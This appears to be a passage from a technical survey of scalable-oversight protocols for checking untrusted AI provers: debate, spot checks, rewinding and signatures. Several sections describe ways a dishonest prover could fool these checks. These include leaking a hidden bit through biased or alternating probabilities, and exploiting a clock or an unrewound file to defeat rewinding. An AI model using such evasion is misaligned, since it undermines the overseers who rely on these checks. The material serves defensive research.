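In the factoring example, the estimator can give estimates on which *x* is almost certainly not prime and exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover earns nothing. Whichever range the prover chooses probably contains no factor, so the 90% estimate is too low by ten percentage points. After the next split into ten, each estimate is 99%. By the time a human judges a single number, the remaining error and the prover's reward are both about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

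However, a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims, and all ten are true. The estimator can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives the conclusion a probability of zero, but gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, which is only ten percentage points too low. The honest prover can expose only this small error in any one subclaim, and an even smaller one if the subclaim is split again.

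Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such delicate arguments with a stability condition. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's estimate is wrong by at most *ε*, the probability of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most *ρε*. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has *ρ* = 10. If a claim depends on whether most published studies support it, and two thirds do, then a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In that case *ρ* = 4, however many studies there are. The rewards grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level so that an honest prover gains more from exposing an error late in the debate than it lost earlier.

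The theorem shows that if an honest prover can answer every subclaim in its argument, and every split is stable, it receives an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) over *d* levels of splitting, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that for every prover, some estimator of limited size keeps the prover's average reward to at most 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. Against that estimator, a prover that is right on 70% of questions receives at most about 70% of the minimum guaranteed to an honest prover.

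Training should therefore reward correct answers if it reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first. (In the game from *Neural Interactive Proofs*, the verifier committed first.) The limit on a dishonest prover doesn't require stability, so a prover can't gain by making its argument delicate. However, the protocol also rejects true claims for which the prover has only delicate arguments.

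Several things remain unproven or impractical:

- The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure, and training would have to find the estimator in some other way.
- The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, that is over a billion.
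- The guarantee is an average over questions, so a trained prover could always be wrong on some rare kind of question.
- The human judgment at the last level counts as the truth.

The rewards are also small. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096. Training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, whereas an opponent choosing randomly among ten subclaims at each level would need about 100,000.

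The paper's first version, from 2025, defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version gives the corrected theorem.

### Checking at random, weighted by sensitivity

Li and colleagues, including those three researchers, later designed a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the prover splits that one. This repeats until they reach a claim at the lowest level, which a person judges.

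The measure is called fractional block sensitivity. The opponent gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and it equals the smallest *ρ* in the stability condition. Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the majority conclusion is false, a random choice among the 66 has at least a 1 in 3.9 chance of picking a false subclaim.

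The opponent doesn't need to know which papers are bad. It only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on them.

One debate over *d* levels catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. An honest prover with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the answer after a single loss. The table shows the results for an argument with three levels and 99 subclaims per split.

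| What each conclusion requires | Sensitivity | Debates needed to catch a false claim with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 in favour | 3.9 | about 270 |
| A majority, with 60 of 99 in favour | 5.5 | about 750 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | about 4.5 million |

Each debate requires one human judgment, and the prover has to answer 297 subclaims. The full argument contains 970,299 claims at the lowest level, so the first two cases save a lot of work and the last saves none.

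This guarantee holds for every false claim, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Each model's best strategy is to follow the protocol honestly whatever the other does, which should make training easier than in a game where one side has to anticipate the other.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and all the oracle questions at the lowest level are different, then the judge and an honest opponent must together ask at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d* questions to be right with probability 1 − *ε*. For the first row of the table and 99% reliability, the minimum is 58 questions. Doubly efficient debate is consistent with this bound because, although its judge asks only one question, its opponent has to work through the whole argument.

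The lower bound assumes that the protocol can get information about human judgment only by querying it. The bound is also specific to a given argument, and the same claim may have a less sensitive one. Mathematical proofs, where one wrong step ruins the conclusion, may have no less sensitive alternative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

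### What an honest winner can still reveal

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate on whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover can choose evidence that establishes the bridge is unsafe but also suggests the owners neglected it. The opponent has no reason to object, because the debate is not about the owners.

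Their theorems cover a narrower case, the doubly efficient protocol with random answers. Suppose the prover reveals a hidden bit, a yes or no unrelated to the question, by raising every probability it states by a small amount *Δ* for yes and lowering it by *Δ* for no. Holland and colleagues prove that if *Δ* is below 1/(16*d*), with *d* as in that protocol, an honest opponent's checks keep the prover's chance of winning within 1.4 percentage points of what the underlying computation would give.

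The answers drawn during the debate then reveal the bit gradually, as repeated tosses reveal that a coin is slightly biased. If no step is nearly certain to go one way, the amount revealed over *T* steps grows at least in proportion to *Δ*²*T*, until it reaches a fixed share of the bit. For *K* = 1, the limit on *Δ* is 1/2,400, so revealing a large part of one bit takes on the order of 6 million steps.

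As a partial remedy, the opponent can also object when the stated probabilities have been off in the same direction over the last *W* steps. Holland and colleagues prove that this catches a steady shift of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. An honest prover with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, while a prover that shifts its probabilities this much wins with probability at most 1/150. With a window of 256 steps, the opponent can catch shifts of 1/(16*d*), and catching shifts half as large takes four times as many steps. The judge has to check the whole window, which requires more human judgments.

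The check works only against a shift in one direction. A prover could presumably still reveal the bit by raising its probabilities on odd steps and lowering them on even ones, or the reverse, because the errors would average out. None of this makes the verdict less reliable. The theorems show only that a correct verdict, reached with probabilities accurate enough to survive the opponent's checks, doesn't limit what else the debate conveys.

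### Experiments with debate

*AI safety via debate* included a small test in which two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Most later experiments use text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%.

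Those models had no special training in debate. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained debaters through self-play in 2024 and found that model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single adviser to be persuasive had no such effect. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year and found that it helped most where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In the graph and code experiments described earlier, debate also did worse than questioning a single prover.

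These results are at least two years old, and they test the theorems only indirectly. They measure average accuracy against particular debaters, not soundness. In the reading tasks, the judges lacked access to the text, whereas the theorems concern judges who lack the time to check a long argument. The experiments also predate the stability condition, so they can't show how often real arguments meet it.

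Debate-like training has since reached a larger scale in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, from 2025. In its training, one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have so far offered only recommendations for training with prover-estimator debate. They suggest giving the two models different roles, reading the estimator's probabilities from its token probabilities, and updating the estimator several times for each prover update. As of July 2026, they still listed as an open question how to turn the protocol into practical training.

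## One prover checked with a few human judgments

Debate works only if at least one of the two models is honest and able to expose the other's errors. The protocols Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 do not require this. A verifier questions a single untrusted prover and asks the oracle only a few questions. As in a debate, acceptance certifies that the output follows from people's judgments, but does not show how the model arrived at it.

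No such protocol can work for every computation and every oracle, so Chen and colleagues restrict one or the other.

### When every answer matters

Suppose a computation asks the oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is even, so changing any one answer changes the output. A cheating prover can pick a question at random, pretend that its answer is the opposite, and otherwise run the honest prover's program. Unless the verifier asks the oracle that question, everything it sees is consistent with a true claim. A verifier that asks *q* questions therefore detects the deception with probability at most *q*/1,000. To accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third of the time, it must ask at least 334 questions.

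Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved a general version of this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (ROM stands for random oracle model). If the oracle's answers are random, no protocol can check every *t*-step computation with a number of verifier queries that grows more slowly than *t*. Extra rounds don't help, because the cheating prover can follow the honest program in every round. Cryptography doesn't help either, because cheating takes hardly more computation than proving honestly.

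### Tolerating some wrong answers

A computation is *ε*-robust if changing up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers never changes its output. To make such a computation produce a false output, a prover has to give many false answers, so random checks will probably find one.

Suppose a company accepts a draft contract of 1,000 passages if its lawyer would judge at least 900 of them clear. If the lawyer would approve only 800 passages of a particular draft, the prover has to falsely label at least 100 passages as clear to get it accepted. Once the prover has committed to an answer for every passage, the lawyer can read 44 passages at random and will find a false answer with 99% probability, and one false answer is enough to reject the prover's list. Without the list, the lawyer could only estimate the share of clear passages, and telling 80% from 90% with the same reliability would take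 roughly 270 passages.

One false answer, however, is enough to get a draft with 899 clear passages accepted, so the company's rule is not robust for every draft. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) uses a definition of robustness that applies to one input at a time and only when the claim is false. This definition separates the protected drafts from the unprotected ones, but close cases remain unprotected.

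Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a contract in which every passage must be correct. Taken literally, that requirement isn't robust, and spot checks would probably miss a single bad passage, like the loophole in the last section.

### A list the verifier never reads in full

When the computation's questions are fixed in advance, the prover could send all its answers. A program would compute the output from them, and a person would check a sample of the answers. This requires fewer human judgments, but the program still has to do the rest of the computation.

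To reduce this work too, Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long list. It can't detect every flaw that way, so the guarantee is weaker than usual. The verifier rejects with high probability if making the list acceptable would require changing at least a fraction *ε* of its positions. The protocol for independent questions has three steps:

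1. The prover runs the computation and records every question with its answer. The two parties then run a proof of proximity for the claim that the computation outputs "yes" with this list. At the end, the verifier knows which positions it needs to read, a number proportional to 1/*ε*.
2. The prover sends the questions and answers at those positions. The verifier uses them to finish the proof of proximity and puts the same questions to the oracle.
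3. The prover uses GKR, the layered proof described earlier, to show that the computation does ask those questions at those positions.

Without the last step, the prover could replace a question about a bad clause with one about a good clause and answer it truthfully. GKR works here because the questions depend only on the input.

Although the prover never commits to its list, the input and the oracle together determine the true list, which is the one the proof of proximity is about. If the claim is false, robustness means that the true list is far from every list that would produce a "yes". A prover that reports the selected entries truthfully will therefore almost certainly fail the proof of proximity. If it falsifies an answer, the oracle contradicts it, and if it falsifies a question, it will almost certainly fail GKR. The soundness error is at most the sum of the errors of the two proofs,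 even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Suppose the lawyer first judges which definitions in the contract are ambiguous, then reviews every clause that uses an ambiguous one. The second set of questions depends on the first set of answers, so GKR can no longer show that the questions are right.

Adding another proof of proximity, to show that the second-level questions follow from the first-level list, is not enough to fix this, because it establishes only that they follow from some list close to the true one. Robustness protects the final output but not the intermediate questions, and changing a single judgment about a definition can bring up different clauses. The prover could therefore choose among many second-level lists after learning which positions the verifier will read, whereas the proof of proximity for the final output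 is sound only if the list is fixed beforehand.

Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover first send a checksum of each level's list. Many lists share any given checksum, but two different lists that are both close to the same list always have different checksums. In a small version, the prover writes 1 for yes and 0 for no, then sends the sum of the answers and the sum of each answer multiplied by its position. The answers 1, 0, 1, 1 give 3 and 8. Changing only the second answer gives 4 and 10, and changing only the third gives 2 and 5.

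In general, the two sums single out one list among all those that differ from the true one in at most one place. If two different lists of this kind have the same first sum, one must be higher than the other in one position and lower by the same amount in another, so their second sums differ. Allowing for *ρ* changes takes 2*ρ* numbers, which Chen and colleagues compute with a Reed–Solomon code.

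The protocol then works backwards from the output. The proof for the output requires the prover to reveal some second-level entries. A further proof shows that the questions in those entries follow from the first-level list, which requires the prover to reveal some first-level entries. GKR connects those first-level entries to the input. Each proof of proximity also shows that the lists match their checksums.

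The soundness argument runs in the other direction, from input to output. The input determines the true first-level list, and at most one list close to it matches the checksum. That list determines the second-level questions, and so on up to the output. The prover may have falsified a few answers at each level, but too few in total to change the output of a robust computation.

### What the four protocols cost

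Chen and colleagues prove four theorems. In the table, *ℓ* is the number of questions the computation sends to the oracle, *d* is the number of levels, *D* is the length of the computation's longest chain of operations, and *n* is the length of the input. The entries omit the length of each question, factors that depend on the desired security, and minor logarithmic factors in the first three resource columns.

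| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, independent questions | Any prover | *εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n* | 1/*ε* | *D* |
| Robust computation, *d* levels of questions | Any prover | *d*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *d*/*ε* | *dD* |
| Robust computation, any questions | Provers with limited computing time | 1/*ε* + *n* | 1/*ε* | Constant |
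| Any computation, low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing time | *n* | 1 | log *n* |

The term *εℓD* can cancel the savings. For a computation with a million questions and a depth of 20, *ε* = 10% makes this term 2 million, and the verifier might as well read the whole list. A computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can use the smaller value. That reduces the term to 20,000 but raises the number of oracle queries from the order of 10 to the order of 1,000.

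The verifier also always reads the input. If the input is a contract, a program still reads the whole text, and the protocol mainly reduces the number of human judgments needed.

### Committing to the answers first

The constant-round protocol is the simplest of the four, because a commitment removes the need for checksums:

1. The prover puts all its questions and answers into a Merkle tree and sends the root.
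2. It proves that it knows a list that matches the root, and that with this list the computation asks these questions and outputs "yes". For this it uses a short argument that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
3. The verifier picks 2/*ε* positions at random. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction *ε* of the answers are false, the probability that every check misses them is below 14%. For *ε* = 1%, this takes 200 human judgments, and 459 would reduce the probability to 1%. These numbers are the same whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a billion. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes protocols for robust computations more efficient by resetting the prover, as the next section describes.

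These figures assume that an honest prover knows every answer. A model that mispredicts 1% of people's judgments would fail at least one of 200 checks 87% of the time, even if its claim were true. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks and a computation that tolerates more errors. The protocols also assume an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. If two lawyers disagree about a passage, the verifier can't tell whether a prover that contradicts one of them is dishonest or honestly agrees with the other.

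### One question at a random point

If the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, a single query is enough, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. Suppose the oracle returns *z*² + 1 modulo 101, and a computation asks it about 3 and 5. The prover finds a polynomial for the questions, *G*(*i*) = 2*i* + 1, which equals 3 at *i* = 1 and 5 at *i* = 2. It also computes a polynomial for the answers, *F*(*i*) = 4*i*² + 4*i* + 2, which equals 10 and 26 at the same points. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation outputs "yes" with these questions and answers.

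The verifier now picks a random point, say 10, and the prover reveals that *G*(10) = 21 and *F*(10) = 38. The verifier asks the oracle about 21 and gets 442, which is 38 modulo 101. If either answer had been false, *F* would have been a different polynomial, and the check at a random point would almost certainly have failed, as in sumcheck.

However, the computation never included a query about 21. The protocol needs an oracle that can answer at arbitrary points, which a person can't do. A database can be extended to a polynomial in the same way as a network's weights, but someone the verifier trusts must then evaluate that polynomial on request. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

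### How robust is real reasoning?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. This is a good reason to design robust procedures, but it doesn't make existing arguments robust. In a derivation of 1,000 steps, one invalid step can invalidate the conclusion, so *ε* has to be below 1/1,000. The protocol would need more than 2,000 checks, over twice the number of steps.

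They suggest adding redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Against a dishonest prover, repeating every question can make the computation slightly less robust, because the prover can concentrate its lies on one step. If the verifier's procedure asks about each of the 1,000 steps once, the prover can falsify a step with one false answer out of 1,000, or 0.1%. If it asks about each step five times, the prover needs three false answers out of 5,000, or 0.06%.

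Repetition works better when a single step is decisive and everyone knows which one. Asking about it 1,001 times alongside 999 unimportant questions would force the prover to falsify 501 answers out of 2,000, about a quarter. But a verifier who knew which step was decisive could just check that step.

Majority votes reduce honest mistakes if people make them independently. If five reviewers each misjudge a passage 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if all five always make the same mistakes, perhaps because the passage relies on a definition none looked up, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Spot checks can't reveal a shared mistake, because the people doing the checks make it too.

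Some arguments are robust to wrong judgments. In the last section's example of 66 supporting papers out of 99, at least 17 judgments (17%) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. But the verifier needs to know this percentage beforehand. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent calculates how sensitive each conclusion is. A single-prover protocol has no opponent to do this, and overestimating *ε* voids the guarantee. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough, and nobody seems to have measured this. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, so the protocols don't cover tasks that people don't know how to break into steps.

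### Proofs without a conversation

An AI assistant may consult databases and people many times over a long task, and its user may want a proof that covers everything so far. Goldwasser and Kalai showed in November 2026 how a prover can keep a short proof and update it after every step, without storing the earlier steps. The verifier prepares a secret key that determines which oracle answers it will check, and the prover doesn't know which ones they are. For robust computations, the number of checks is proportional to 1/*ε* and to the desired level of security. The result is an argument, because it relies on learning with errors, a standard cryptographic assumption.

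Robustness then has to hold for whatever state the proof covers. Suppose the assistant counts yeses and reports the majority at the end. It may take hundreds of false answers to make the reported majority wrong, but a single false answer turns a running count of 612 into 613. The prover can certify the final verdict this way, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the running count.

Only the holder of the secret key can check the proof, and Goldwasser and Kalai prove that this restriction is hard to avoid. If a public verifier uses no randomness and looks at only a few of the answers that determine a majority, a cheating prover can work out which answers it will look at and choose a case in which those are yes and nearly all the others are no. The verifier then accepts, although the true majority is no and the claim meets the robustness condition.

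The full theorem applies when the public parameters are much shorter than the input and the prover can choose its claim after seeing those parameters. It covers the hashing method that removed the rounds from sumcheck. However, for each verifier, the proof constructs an oracle whose answers are arranged to defeat that verifier. Human judgments presumably aren't arranged this way, so hashing might still work in practice.

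### Keeping the evidence private

Checking a claim can expose the evidence for it. An employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgment of confidential medical records. Zero-knowledge proofs can protect secrets in ordinary computations. FlashProve, for example, uses them to protect a network's weights. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method can do the same for computations that consult an oracle.

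The proof resembles a problem in drug discovery, where a table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for every laboratory test. A company claims to have a molecule that passes all the tests, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. Anyone who wants a test result has to submit the structure.

Suppose no such molecule exists. A dishonest company picks a structure at random, pretends it passed every test, and otherwise follows the protocol. The verifier can discover this only by having that molecule tested, which requires knowing its structure. So if the protocol is sound, the messages must let the verifier work out the structure. An honest company sends the same kind of messages, so its verifier also learns the secret structure.

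The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The oracle's answers are uniformly random.
- The honest prover and verifier run in time polynomial in the length of the computation. The verifier may take longer than the computation itself and ask the oracle more questions.
- Soundness has to hold only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time.
- Privacy means only that an honest verifier can't afterwards produce the secret, or another one that would pass the same tests. It may learn partial information.

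Even with such modest requirements, the probabilities of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and revealing a valid secret must add up to more than 36% for long computations, so at least one of them is above 12%.

Robustness doesn't avoid the problem, because a single spot check may contain the whole secret, such as a molecule's structure. Debate doesn't avoid it either, because if both models know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only the prover knows it, one can treat the honest opponent and the judge as a single verifier, and the theorem applies as long as the opponent runs in polynomial time. But real test results aren't random, since similar molecules often behave alike. A method designed for a particular kind of evidence might still keep it private.

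### Signed answers

Chiesa et al. and Goldwasser and Kalai both show that digital signatures avoid these limits. The physician or laboratory signs each answer together with its question. The prover then proves that it holds a complete record of the computation in which every signature is valid. This is an ordinary claim about data, so the prover can establish it in zero knowledge, and the verifier doesn't have to check any answers with the oracle. The computation doesn't need to be robust, because the prover would have to forge a signature to change even one answer. Anyone with the signer's public key can check the proof.

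The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and protect the signing key. The signer also sees every question, so the secret is hidden from the verifier but not from the physician or the laboratory.

For human oversight, the larger burden is that somebody has to answer every question and sign each answer. In a spot-checked protocol, a model can predict most of the judgments and people confirm only a few. With signatures, a contract with 1,000 passages would need 1,000 signed judgments, because a model can't predict a signature. Signatures therefore make most sense where the answers already exist, as with laboratory results or database records, or where many people will rely on the same proof.

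## Rewinding the model between questions

The protocols in the last section use checksums, a Merkle tree or signatures to stop a prover from changing its answers. A simpler method is available to a verifier that controls the computer running the model. It can save the model's state, ask a question, and restore the saved state before asking another, so that the model has no memory of the first. In October 2026 Ziyi Guan, Yael Tauman Kalai, Ron Rothblum and Zoe Xi built a protocol of this kind, which they call a rewindable interactive proof, in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Like the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues, it certifies that an output follows from the oracle's answers but doesn't show how the model arrived at that output.

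The method suits a developer checking its own model. In one of the paper's examples, a developer trains a model to decide from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. Having an expert read all the records would be too expensive for a single training label. A customer of a hosted model can't use the method, because the provider controls the machine.

### Four countries and three colours

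Suppose four countries all border one another, which makes six borders. The prover claims to have coloured the countries with three colours so that no two neighbours match. This is impossible, because each country would need its own colour. The verifier picks one of the six borders at random and asks for the colours of the countries on either side.

If the prover receives both questions in one conversation, it can always pass. It answers "red" for the first country and, with that answer still in its context, answers "blue" for the second.

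With rewinding, the verifier saves the prover's state before asking anything. It asks about the first country, restores the state and asks about the second. The prover can't tell whether the verifier has already asked about another country, so its answer can depend only on the country in the question. Its answers for the four countries therefore amount to a fixed colouring, even if it never wrote one down. Every fixed colouring gives at least one pair of neighbours the same colour, so the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/6. After 26 tests with freshly chosen borders, the probability of catching it at least once is over 99%.

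### Long strings that the verifier barely reads

This test would almost always miss a single bad border on a map with a million borders. An interactive oracle proof avoids the problem by having the prover encode its data so that a false claim leaves errors in many places. In each round, the prover sends a long encoded string and the verifier reads a few symbols of it. ("Oracle" means only that the verifier can look up any symbol it chooses.) Between strings, the verifier sends random challenges, and each new string depends on the challenges so far. The repeated folding of a network's weights, described earlier, follows this pattern.

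The prover has to fix each string before it learns where the verifier will read and what the next challenge is. Sending the whole string would fix it, but the string is at least as long as the record of the computation, so it is too long for the verifier to receive. Practical systems send a Merkle root instead, which makes the proof depend on cryptography.

### Fixing a string without sending it

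Guan and colleagues show how to convert any interactive oracle proof into a rewindable one. The exchange works like this:

1. The prover computes its first string and keeps it. The verifier saves the prover's state.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge. The prover computes its second string, and the verifier saves the state again. They continue in this way until the last string.
3. To read symbol 17 of the first string, the verifier restores the first saved state and asks for symbol 17.
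4. To read symbol 40 of the same string, it restores the first state again and asks for symbol 40.
5. To read the second string, it restores the second saved state. In that state, the prover has seen the first challenge but none of the later ones, and none of the verifier's questions about symbols.
6. The verifier runs the checks of the original interactive oracle proof on the symbols it has received.

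A cheating prover gains nothing by not computing a string in step 1 and making up each symbol when asked. Each saved state already determines the prover's reply to every possible question, and these replies form a string. The prover therefore does no better than one that sent this string in full at the start. The soundness error is the same as for the original proof, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

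An honest prover benefits from this too. It can wait to compute a symbol until the verifier asks for it, whereas a prover that sends a Merkle root must compute the whole string to hash it.

Two isolated provers, described in the first section, offer another way to avoid cryptography. But a verifier that checks one randomly chosen reply with the second prover will usually miss an inconsistent answer. For a proof with 100 questions and a soundness error of 1/3, the two-prover version guarantees only that the error is at most 99.3%. The verifier needs about 690 repetitions to bring that bound below 1%, compared with five when it can rewind the model.

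In principle, though, the two methods can establish the same claims. A prover that the verifier can rewind acts like several isolated provers, so rewindable proofs cover NEXP, the class discussed in the first section.

### What the theorem guarantees

The prover runs a computation that consults an oracle, records the result of every step, including the oracle's answers, and encodes the record. An interactive oracle proof then shows that the encoded record is close to the encoding of a valid run with the claimed output, provided the recorded oracle answers are correct. To check these answers, the verifier picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers each question and its recorded answer with the prover's help, and asks the oracle the same question.

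As in the last section, the computation must be *ε*-robust, so that a false output requires false answers to more than a fraction *ε* of the questions. The protocol doesn't need the checksums that Chen and colleagues used for questions that depend on earlier answers, because the prover fixes the record of all questions and answers before the verifier picks any.

For a computation with *S* steps, *n* input bits and *m* output bits, the main theorem gives these bounds for one run, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors:

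| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Soundness error | 1/3, against any prover that the verifier can fully rewind |
| Verifier's time | *n* + *m* + 1/*ε* |
| Oracle queries | 1/*ε* |
| Honest prover's time | *n* + *m* + *S* + 1/*ε* |
| Rounds | log(*n* + *m* + *S*) |
| Verifier's preparation, once per computation | *n* + *m* + *S* |

An honest prover with a true claim always succeeds. The soundness error of 1/3 is the sum of 1/12 for the proof about the record, 1/12 for recovering entries from it, and 1/6 for the spot checks. If *ε* is 1%, the spot checks take 180 oracle queries. The verifier can reduce the error by restoring the prover to its initial state and running the protocol again. After 26 runs, the error is below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in a trillion.

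The verifier has to read the description of the computation at least once, in the preparation step, because changing one step of the computation can change its output. This is worthwhile if the same computation runs on many inputs, because the verifier's time afterward hardly depends on the computation's size. It no longer includes the term from the last section, 2 million in one example, that could cancel the verifier's savings. Chen and colleagues' shortest protocol also avoids this term, but it relies on a hash function, and its prover's time is only guaranteed to be polynomial, whereas the prover's time here is proportional to the size of the computation.

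### Majority votes on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the classifier from the original debate experiment, which guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The classifier serves as the oracle. The computation runs it on many random views of one image and outputs whether it classifies more than half of them as a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

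The team could calculate the robustness of each computation exactly, and the median was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. A robustness of 0.31 means about 81% of the views give the correct digit, so 31% of the answers would have to change to overturn the majority.

The number of oracle queries depends on the robustness. The team wanted a total soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰ in a single run, and allowed 2⁻⁴¹ of that error for the spot checks. If at least 31% of the recorded answers are false (a robustness of 0.31), *t* random checks all miss them with probability at most 0.69^*t*. The smallest *t* for which this is at most 2⁻⁴¹ is 77. A robustness of 0.30 requires 80 queries and 0.32 requires 74, matching the team's reported range of 74 to 80. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the computation.

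The table gives medians over up to 50 images. The last two columns compare the time each party took with the time needed to run the computation directly.

| Views | Verifier's oracle queries | Direct computation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.064 μs | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 14.9 μs | 46 times | 117 times |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 238 μs | 4.0 times | 65 times |
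| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier becomes faster than direct computation only at about 7 million views, because the team had computed the classifier's answers in advance and each oracle query was a table lookup that took a fraction of a nanosecond. If a person took one second to answer each query, the largest direct computation would take over two years of continuous work, while the verifier's 80 queries would take 80 seconds. The prover would still need to know or predict all 67 million answers.

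Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and list several limitations. The most important is that the task doesn't need a prover, because the verifier could estimate the majority by classifying about as many random views as it checks in the protocol. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the computations in this experiment did neither.

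The images were also unusually easy. The team kept the first 50 test images for which the computation accepted the correct digit with a robustness of at least 1/8 (12.5%). The classifier gives the correct digit on 59.4% of views on average. An image with that average rate would have a robustness of about 9.4%, and the verifier would need 288 queries. The views were random, whereas in the debate experiment the competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. All the reported runs used honest provers, so they measure the resources the protocol uses, while the soundness error is derived mathematically.

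### Proving without a hash function

No other protocol for oracle computations had an implementation, so the team measured the benefit of rewinding on an ordinary computation. They used Flock, which Rothblum also helped design and which proves that a large batch of BLAKE3 hashes is correct. Flock turns an interactive oracle proof into a single message using Merkle trees and hashed challenges. The team kept the interactive oracle proof and replaced this cryptography with rewinding.

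Proving became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For the largest batch, about a million BLAKE3 steps, the time on one processor core fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. There are three reasons for this:

- The prover doesn't have to hash its strings.
- It finishes encoding only the rows that the verifier asks to see.
- It can work with smaller numbers. Hashed challenges let a prover keep retrying, as described earlier, so Flock aims for 128 bits of security. A rewound prover gets one attempt per run while the verifier watches, and 40 bits are enough.

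Anyone can check Flock's proof later, but the rewinding version convinces only the verifier that controlled the machine and anyone who trusts that verifier.

### What the saved state has to include

Soundness fails if the prover can store anything that the verifier doesn't rewind. In the game with four countries, a prover that could write "the first country is red" in a file outside the saved state would pass every time.

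The prover can cheat even without recording the question if it can read a clock that keeps running when the verifier restores the state, and can tell from the time whether it is answering the first or the second question. It calls the first country red and the second blue, whichever countries they are. The two neighbours always get different colours, so the verifier accepts an impossible colouring.

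The saved state must cover everything the prover can read or change. For a language model that only writes text, restoring the state could just mean deleting the later messages from its context. But a model would probably have to run code to compute long encoded strings, since the models tested on Merlin-Bench did much worse without tools. The verifier must then also restore the files and running programs, and cut the model off from websites, shared logs and other copies of itself. Guan and colleagues suggest using trusted hardware or a virtual machine whose full state the verifier can save. They also assume that the saved state includes the prover's source of randomness, so that the same question always gets the same answer.

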